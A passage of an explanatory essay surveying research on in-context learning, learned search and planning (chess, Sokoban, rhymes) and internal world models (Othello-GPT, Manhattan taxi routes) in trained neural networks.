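A more ambitious hypothesis is that transformers learn a learning algorithm. Researchers usually test this using linear regression with hidden coefficients, as in the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each input is a list of 20 numbers, each prompt has its own 20 coefficients, and the outputs contain no noise. The ideal method for this task is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the total squared error.

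Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, showed how a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on this problem. Write the examples as inputs xᵢ with outputs yᵢ, and let the loss be half the total squared error. If the coefficients *w* start at zero, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one update with step size η gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

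and the prediction for a new input *x* is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

An attention layer can compute the same sum. Each example's input xᵢ is its key, its output yᵢ is its value, and the new input x is the query. Ordinary attention converts the matches between the query and the keys into positive numbers that add up to 1. Without that conversion, the layer multiplies each value yᵢ by the match xᵢ · x and adds up the products. Scaling the sum by η gives the prediction above.

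For example, suppose the hidden coefficients are 2 and 3, and the prompt contains (1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → 3 and (1, 1) → 5. The new input is (2, 1), so the right answer is 7. One gradient descent step of size one third moves the coefficients from zero to (7/3, 8/3) and predicts 22/3, or about 7.33. In the attention layer, the new input matches the three examples with strengths 2, 1 and 3. The weighted sum of their outputs is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 22, and a third of that is again about 7.33. The network's weights never change. The "updated" coefficients exist only in the computation on this prompt, and later layers can carry out further steps.

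A construction of this kind shows only that suitable weights exist. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues stress in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that training might not find them. There is some evidence that it does. Von Oswald and colleagues report that their trained weights matched the construction, after allowing for different weights that compute the same thing. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step gives the lowest possible training loss for a single layer of this simplified attention when the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

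The learned procedure also depends on the training data. Ahn and colleagues found that the best single layer performs a *preconditioned* step, which rescales the update along different directions to suit the inputs. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this can converge much faster than plain gradient descent on typical prompts. So the strategy can work for coefficients that were absent from training and still be tuned to the kind of input used in training.

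It is also unclear whether every trained network uses gradient descent to learn from its prompt, even on regression. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that only small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved more like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that larger models also use gradient descent, but transform the data first.

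### Whether this applies to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that these results are weak evidence about ordinary language models. The regression networks trained only on sequences of inputs and outputs, so their training directly rewarded learning from examples. Language models train on text without this fixed structure.

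The constructed weights also differ from those in real models. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, the construction would set over 99.99 percent of the query and key weights to zero, whereas the real model has far fewer weights near zero. The construction also divides the step size by the number of examples, but it does not explain how a model would adjust the divisor from one prompt to the next.

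Shen and colleagues then compared the two kinds of learning in LLaMA-7B. They put up to eight examples in the prompt, or used the same examples to fine-tune the model, which means updating its real weights. Two results stand out:

- **Order.** Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. The prompted model's predictions changed considerably when the same eight examples came in a different order. They changed more than those of models fine-tuned on one example at a time, where order can matter.
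- **Predictions.** Fine-tuning and prompting produced different lists of likely next tokens, and prompting was usually more accurate. On a news classification task, fine-tuning on 8 examples gave 42 percent accuracy. It took 512 examples to reach 69 percent, which is comparable to prompting with far fewer.

This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning in language models *is* gradient descent, but weaker evidence against the idea that some part of the model does something similar. The hypothesis is that the layers update a small model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues could not search everywhere for this hidden model, so they fine-tuned the value weights of one middle layer and one deep layer as stand-ins. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the construction performs one step per layer. They describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

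The question still seems to be open in 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents gradient descent as one theoretical perspective on in-context learning, alongside the view that transformers average over the hypotheses that fit the prompt. The second view resembles the predictors that Wurgaft and colleagues compared with their networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out the gradient-step result in a model that deliberately leaves out the meaning of language. Making this kind of mathematics more precise would not necessarily resolve the objection, which is about models trained on text.

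The dispute also bears on Byrnes's doubt that gradient descent would find a new general method of learning. If the gradient-step account were right about language models, training would have found a general method without anyone intending it, but that method would be gradient descent, which is very old.

### Clusters and rare items

Ordinary text must have some property that makes learning from the prompt worthwhile. Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for this property in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight pictures with their labels, followed by a ninth picture for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could simply memorise the labels.

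In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call *bursty*, the final character had already appeared three times, so the network could copy its label from the context. A second character also appeared three times to prevent the network from succeeding by giving the most common label. To test for in-context learning, they used characters that were absent from training and labeled them 0 or 1 at random. The test sequence included four examples of each of two characters. Guessing between the two labels would be right half the time.

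In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences increased and as the number of characters in training rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each character rarer. Both burstiness and a large number of characters were necessary. This is probably because memorizing a character's label is of little use if the character hardly ever returns, but looking back at earlier examples helps if a rare character tends to appear several times close together. Text has the same pattern. Most documents never mention the Dursleys, but a document that mentions them once will probably mention them again.

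Making memorisation harder seemed to help in-context learning, which improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, and even when its pictures varied more. As the network got better at using labels from the prompt, it got worse at recalling labels from training. In some runs it later went back to relying on memorised labels, as in the relapses described earlier.

Language models can do both, perhaps because some words are far more common than others. When Chan and colleagues made the frequency of each character inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common appeared a tenth as often as the first, one network kept both abilities, memorising the common characters and using the context for new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly this pattern. The experiments used small networks and pictures, so the exact balance may be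 different for text.

The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never did better than chance at in-context learning on the same data, even with the same number of weights as the transformers.

### Whether anyone designed it

No one wrote the procedure by hand. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights to explain what training might produce, but did not install them in a language model. Engineers still had a large influence through the architecture. For example, a small change to the keys gave one-layer models an ability they otherwise lacked.

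Early language models were also not trained specifically to learn in context. Chan and colleagues point out that neither the transformer nor its training objective was designed for this, whereas researchers in 2016 had deliberately set up training to make networks learn from examples in the input. The regression experiments did the same. GPT-3 is a less clear case, because Brown and colleagues built a much larger model partly to test their hope that in-context learning would improve. But they did not train for it directly. They kept the ordinary next-token loss and selected text for its quality and variety.

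The ability is harder to call unforeseen. Brown and colleagues describe the work on GPT-2 as an attempt to have a model take its task from the prompt, and they predicted the general improvement in GPT-3 before they measured it. The details were less predictable. Researchers identified induction heads by analyzing small models after training, and Olsson and colleagues were surprised that most of the improvement came in one short period of training, at about the same point in models of very different sizes.

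## Search and planning inside trained networks

Induction heads copy from earlier text, but finding a good chess move or the last word of a rhyme often requires looking ahead. One way to look ahead is inner search, in which a network compares candidate actions or plans before choosing one. Programmers have written search procedures for decades, but researchers disagree about whether gradient descent would produce one inside a network without anyone designing it.

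### Search as a short description

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that gradient descent would produce networks that carry out their own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that this definition is about what happens inside the system, which has to search through a space of possibilities according to some objective.

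Their simplest example is a network trained on one long maze. The network could store the route as a list of turns, but the list gets longer as the maze does. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze stays the same length. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve every maze after training on only one.

They also argue that varied tasks favour search, and give a toy formula for this. The total effort that goes into choosing good actions in each situation is

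(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

where

- N is the number of situations, each of which needs a completely different policy (a rule for choosing actions);
- P is the total effort available in training;
- x is the effort the network itself puts into searching in each situation;
- f(x) is the training effort it takes to build a network that can search that well.

Optimization effort can be measured in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training is expected to divide its effort between ready-made heuristics and search ability in whatever way gives the most bits per situation. Suppose training can apply 10,000 bits in total, and each bit of search ability takes 100 bits to build. If all 10,000 go into heuristics, training can put 1,000 bits into each of 10 situations, but only 10 bits into each of 1,000. If they all go into search, the network can apply 100 bits in every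 situation, however many there are. Heuristics therefore give more bits per situation when there are fewer than 100 situations, and search gives more when there are over 100.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions, the most important being that the situations have nothing in common. Chess positions share many patterns, so a heuristic for one position often helps in thousands of others, and the effort of learning it isn't really divided among them.

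They also list conditions that would work against search. A limit on running time favours answers worked out in advance. A large part of a search procedure may also have to be in place before it improves anything, which is the same difficulty that gradient descent has with parity. Memory makes search more likely, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search. They expected many networks of 2019 to be collections of finely tuned heuristics. But they thought an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and the moves that could follow.

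### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov replies in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that short descriptions matter much more in programming than in gradient descent. A programmer's time is usually worth more than a computer's, so programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a problem is often some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is tiny, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

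A network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation and memory. Vendrov imagines one with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the weights that produce the best answers within these limits. Comparing candidates takes computation and memory that the network could have used for a better direct method. Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short programs enough to make up for this, because a preference for small weights is not the same as a preference for short descriptions. He thinks the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics."

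He makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. If there are no shortcuts, a network loses little by searching, and simplicity bias could be enough to make training favour search.

John Wentworth, whom Vendrov quotes as a proponent of the compression argument, answered that efficient search mostly uses heuristics that help with many different goals, rather than listing complete plans. In a maze, for example, you can use the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, to decide which corridors to try first. This works for any start and any exit. Search can also split a problem into smaller ones. Getting to a point halfway through the maze is another maze problem, so the same procedure can solve it. A network that reuses one procedure needs less machinery than one with a separate method for each goal.

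### What counts as search

Vendrov and Wentworth meant different things by "search." Vendrov meant comparing candidates, and he considered a procedure more search-like the more candidates it compared. Wentworth defined a general search process as one that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, regardless of how it produces the plan.

These definitions disagree about whether people search when they solve hard problems. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth says people spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and he calls this search. Vendrov thinks they evaluate a few dozen possibilities at most, and calls it "not very search-like." He also objects that Wentworth's wording would cover Gauss-Jordan elimination, a close relative of the method that solves parity, which calculates the answer directly without considering wrong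 ones. Another reader objects that the wording would even cover a table of stored answers. Wentworth replies that his definition excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

Keeping these definitions separate resolves much of the dispute. Vendrov's point about how much computation search takes applies strongly to a network that tries thousands of complete plans, but much less to one that breaks a problem into pieces and has good rules for handling them. Wentworth's point about compactness applies to a procedure that accepts many different goals, and a network could have an efficient planner for one game without having such a procedure. They still disagree about how strongly gradient descent favours compact procedures. *Searching for Search*, a post from later in 2022, goes further and says that thinking about the general class of computation makes it clear that nobody really knows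 what search is.

Experiments can avoid some of this trouble by testing narrower claims: that a network represents future actions, that those representations affect what it does now, that it compares alternatives, and that the same machinery works for other goals.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a good test because Vendrov and Hubinger both commented on something close to it. Vendrov considered AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with an ordinary search program. He was unsure whether the network alone searches. He expected that it does not, but noted that it is trained to imitate the results of a search.

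*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. With the engine's search program switched off, the network had to pick each move in a single pass through its 15 layers, yet it still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a text, so researchers can examine what it has stored for a particular square.

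They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move. They discarded the ones that Leela got wrong and the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough for the easier ones. That left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move.

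If Leela looks ahead, it should store information about the third move on the square where the moved piece will land. To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with the activity from a slightly different input. They changed a detail of the board, such as one piece, so that Leela preferred a different move but the weaker network's output barely changed. They ran Leela on the original board, swapped in the activity from the changed board for one square in one layer, and measured how far the probability of the right move fell.

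In layer 10, swapping the activity on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The comparison excluded the first move's landing square and the square that had been changed, because both would matter anyway. Of the remaining 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

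They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Leela has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting only the one for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads attend only to squares that a particular piece, such as a knight, could reach. Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from passing on information about what the piece would do after landing on its third-move square. In 60 percent of the puzzles they tested this way, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. They also trained a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the third move from Leela's internal activity.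 It identified the landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The probe alone would be weak evidence that the future move helps Leela choose its present one, because a network can contain information it never uses. The interventions are much better evidence. They don't show that Leela compares several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. The researchers also picked puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely to be useful. In 83 percent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move, usually because Leela had sacrificed a piece there. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

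*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed this up and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances. Cruz also found evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences of moves, which brings it closer to search in Vendrov's sense. But how Leela looked ahead varied a lot from one position to another.

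Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten puzzles" to find out whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors (expectations about which moves are usually good) override look-ahead. So Leela seems to contain both the look-ahead that Hubinger and colleagues predicted for chess and the heuristics that Vendrov predicted for networks in general.

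All of this machinery is specific to chess, and attention heads that follow the moves of knights and rooks are unlikely to be useful elsewhere. It is also undesigned only in a limited sense. Nobody built look-ahead into the network's weights, but this version of Leela learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen with the help of a search program, so its training rewarded it for reproducing the results of search in a single pass.

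### A puzzle game without a planner

Agents trained on Sokoban had no search program to imitate. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on randomly generated levels with four boxes, using only reinforcement learning. The network had no copy of the rules and no built-in procedure for planning. It did have a memory, and it ran its three layers three times before each move. They compared it with other networks, some of which had a structure designed to help with planning:

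| Network | Structure for planning | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRC, their own network | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | none | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | none | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | simulates future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | builds a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | works out the value of each position step by step | 12% | 56% |

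Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new levels, learn from fairly little data and do better with more computation time, and their network did all three. But a very good set of heuristics might pass the same tests. A ResNet, which has no memory, solved 96 percent of the levels, so a high score doesn't show whether a network is planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. For every square, they trained a small probe to predict whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had pushed anything. The routes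 grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, which resembles bidirectional search. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its internal plans became more accurate during that time.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short route. They then changed the agent's internal activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never use and the start of the long route as its next direction. When they changed the representation of the agent's own path in the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for random changes of a similar size. For the path of a box, the figures were 81 percent and 4 percent. The interventions on boxes worked less often in earlier layers, and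 only 56 percent of the time in the first.

These results are strong evidence that the plans are not just a by-product. The evidence that the agent *evaluates* its plans is weaker because it consists of examples. In one, the agent first plans an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one.

### How the Sokoban agent builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in another copy of this network. They found that it stores plans in what they call path channels. A path channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the level, that stands for a single direction. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The network changes these numbers using kernels, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Roughly,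 it does the following:

1. Some kernels recognise boxes, targets and the agent, and start short pieces of path beside them.
2. Others extend each piece by one square, forward from a box or backward from a target. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than the ones that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels pass these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route grow.
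4. Where pieces of path conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target, with a wall between them. A piece of path grows right from the box until it reaches the wall. The negative number there then spreads back towards the box, and a path around the wall can replace the first one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this description by repeatedly clearing some channels from the network's memory while letting it recompute them from the current view of the level. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. To account for the difference in group size, they also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3 percent. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different starting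 weights.

Some of the channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves from there to the end of the level. Having both kinds lets the network keep plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, so that longer paths did not fade out. The procedure therefore isn't restricted to small boards, although a person who understood it had to adjust the network to make it work on the larger one.

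This procedure does not clearly meet either definition of search. Alternative pieces of path compete, but the network does not list complete plans and score each one. The procedure relies on subproblems and local rules that take little compute, as Wentworth would expect, but it only works for pushing boxes to targets. Sokoban is fairly close to Vendrov's exception, because its levels are random and shortcuts are likely to fail on many of them. The network also had the memory that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour search.

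Unlike parity, the procedure was probably also easy to learn in small steps. A kernel that extends paths by one square already helps when a box is close to its target, and applying it repeatedly extends the paths further. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measured how much eight extra steps of thinking helped during training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent learned to solve the medium levels without the extra steps.

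Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an agent trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban. So planning isn't limited to one game or one architecture. But each agent learned to plan for a single game, and Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

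Next-token loss can reward planning, even though it scores a language model on one token at a time. A poet who wants a rhyme often picks the last word of a line first and then writes towards it. A model that does the same can predict the words in the middle of the line better than one that doesn't look ahead.

As Jenner and colleagues recount, Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a probe can to some extent read later tokens from a language model's activity at an earlier position. The 2023 study did not focus on whether this information affects what the model writes next.

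In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model plans ahead. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

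The plan in this example reaches seven words ahead, about as far as Leela at its best, though words and chess moves are hardly comparable. Two candidate words were active at once, but this is only weak evidence of search, because Claude might have recalled a few rhyming words and taken the strongest without working out how each line would turn out. The experiment covers only rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Claude uses the same mechanism to plan an argument or a computer program. Still, nobody trained Claude to choose its rhymes this way, and a language model does far more varied work than an agent that only plays Sokoban.

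### Searching in writing

The planning described so far has to fit within a network's internal computation, which for Leela and Claude is limited by the number of layers before each output. A language model can loosen this limit with a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Llama 3.1 405B performs about 500 sequential steps per token, so 200 tokens of reasoning would allow up to 100,000. The model can also use the text as memory by reading what it wrote earlier.

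For example, suppose a model needs two numbers that add to 20 and multiply to 91. It can write that 10 and 10 give 100, which is too high, that 8 and 12 give 96, which is closer, and that 7 and 13 give 91. Comparing these three candidates and picking the right one is search even on Vendrov's definition. A model can use the same kind of trial and error to look for a bug in a program or a gap in an alibi, which is closer to the general procedure Wentworth has in mind.

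Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list chain of thought as a search method, alongside best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Engineers designed the search in best-of-N, where an outside program collects several answers from the model and keeps the best. In a chain of thought, the model's own output supplies the next attempt and determines when to abandon it. Bush and colleagues see a resemblance between how their Sokoban agent revises its plans and how DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself in its written reasoning.

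Written reasoning weakens Vendrov's argument because the amount of computation is no longer fixed before the model sees the problem. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning for a harder problem. Written reasoning also makes search easier for gradient descent to find. People record failed attempts and corrections in worked solutions, forum threads and debugging notes, so a model can learn much of the pattern by predicting text, just as a network learns parity more easily when its training data include the intermediate steps. Because the model has these examples to learn from, its written search is weaker evidence that gradient descent can find a planning method by itself than the Sokoban agent is.

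## Models of the world or collections of shortcuts

To plan, a network has to predict where its moves will lead. It could do this with a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produces the data. It could also rely on a large collection of heuristics that cover the situations it usually meets. An accurate model of the rules should keep working in new situations, whereas heuristics fail outside the range they cover. Researchers have mostly compared the two explanations in board games, street maps, planetary orbits and arithmetic, where they know the true state and rules.

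### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not which player owns them.

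Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square was represented by an arbitrary token, and the input included no rules, board or information about which squares were adjacent. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 percent.

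They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe, itself a small neural network, got 1.7 percent of squares wrong, whereas similar probes on an untrained network got about 26 percent wrong. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, did much worse on the trained network, getting about a fifth of squares wrong.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained on this distinction were 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for earlier linear probes trained to tell black from white. Researchers can therefore miss a representation because they describe the state differently from how the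 network encodes it.

A probe doesn't show that the network uses the board, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity alone. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorised common sequences of moves. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a fixed list of numbers for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity in each layer.

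The result also doesn't seem to depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT seems to track flipped discs using many narrow rules, although a programmer could write one procedure that works anywhere on the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin and colleagues, describes a neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward module) that responds when a player has just moved on square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent's colour. The neuron does not do the same for similar patterns elsewhere on the board. Its response also doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4 before the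 move, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

Lin and colleagues found many neurons that recognise legal moves in a similar way. For three quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, they found a neuron in the middle layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly. Disabling one of these neurons usually had only a small effect, perhaps because others promoted the same move. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it does not. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for such neurons with decision trees, which describe a neuron's behaviour as a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board.

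Nanda and colleagues found signs of another shortcut. From about the middle of a game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it represents the whole board correctly. This may be because few squares are still empty and many of them are legal moves. But changing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

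The architecture probably explains some of Othello-GPT's reliance on local rules. A person follows the game by updating the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game, since each update depends on the result of the previous one. Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One reader of the 2024 post argued that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this network can do.

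Othello-GPT therefore represents the state of the game well, but it seems to encode the game's rules only as many local ones. These local rules are general enough for almost any position on an ordinary board. By contrast, engineers built the Sokoban network to apply the same weights at every square, which helps explain why its planning procedure could be extended to a larger board.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

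A network can also predict legal moves without representing the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a predictor that ignores the board and chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

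Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that use longer sequences:

- **Compression.** If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** If two sequences lead to different states, the network should accept the continuations that are possible from only one of them in that state and reject them in the other.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination in Manhattan, followed by a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn. For new pairs of places, 97 percent of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. The other tests gave very different results,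 with 1 as a perfect score for compression and distinction:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

To create the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The network trained on random walks performed well until they replaced three quarters of its turns, when only 51 percent of its routes were valid.

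They also tried to draw the street map that the networks' routes implied. For the random-walk network, the map had streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to cross above others. Random errors didn't seem to explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

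The training data also mattered in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, but one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did badly. It failed at once when the researchers forced unexpected moves. Strong play and efficient taxi routes cover only a narrow range of situations, so a network can predict them without learning much about the rest. Language models showed a similar weakness on logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave complete information but scored only 0.21 on compression.

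### A good map and a lost driver

The random-walk network could make a wrong turn because its map of the streets is wrong or because it represents its current location incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network to find out which. They could identify the current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. To test the map, they trained probes to predict which intersection a turn leads to. The probes were right for 89 percent of legal turns from intersections excluded from their training.

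They also tested whether the network uses this map. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they changed its position on the map to another intersection that was also one move away but in a different direction. The network chose the right turn for the new position in 93 percent of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when they inserted random intersections. The network also has an internal compass that points to the destination. Without the compass, its turns were still legal but it rarely reached distant places.

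Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to how the network stores its position. It represents over 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation between them fits into 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap (*superposition*). An intersection's representation is on average about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's, so activating one also activates the other about two thirds as strongly. This overlap usually causes no errors, but the signal for the true position weakens after many moves if the destination is still far away. A wrong intersection can then become the most active and lead to a turn that does not exist on the real street.

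The tests often produced such situations, which were very rare in training. In the compression test, the network represented the right intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during long continuations. So a network can fail a behavioural test even when it has the right map, and it can pass one without representing the state.

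When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent in the test used for the reconstructed map. But the success rate with detours rose only from 63 to 72 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The improvement supports their explanation, but many of the failures remain.

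Their defence also applies only to the random-walk network. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, they could identify only 13 and 17 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy, and their probes for streets also did poorly. Both networks still represented direction, which seems to be enough for most ordinary routes when combined with some knowledge of legal turns. The original conclusion therefore looks right for these two networks.

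A smaller network trained on random walks developed the compass and learned to predict legal turns before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. It seems to have first grouped intersections with the same legal turns, then separated the members of each group. If so, the network learned a shortcut on the way to learning the map, and each stage could reduce the loss by itself. The grouping also remained useful afterwards, because confusing two intersections does little harm if the same turns are legal at both.

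### Orbits without gravity

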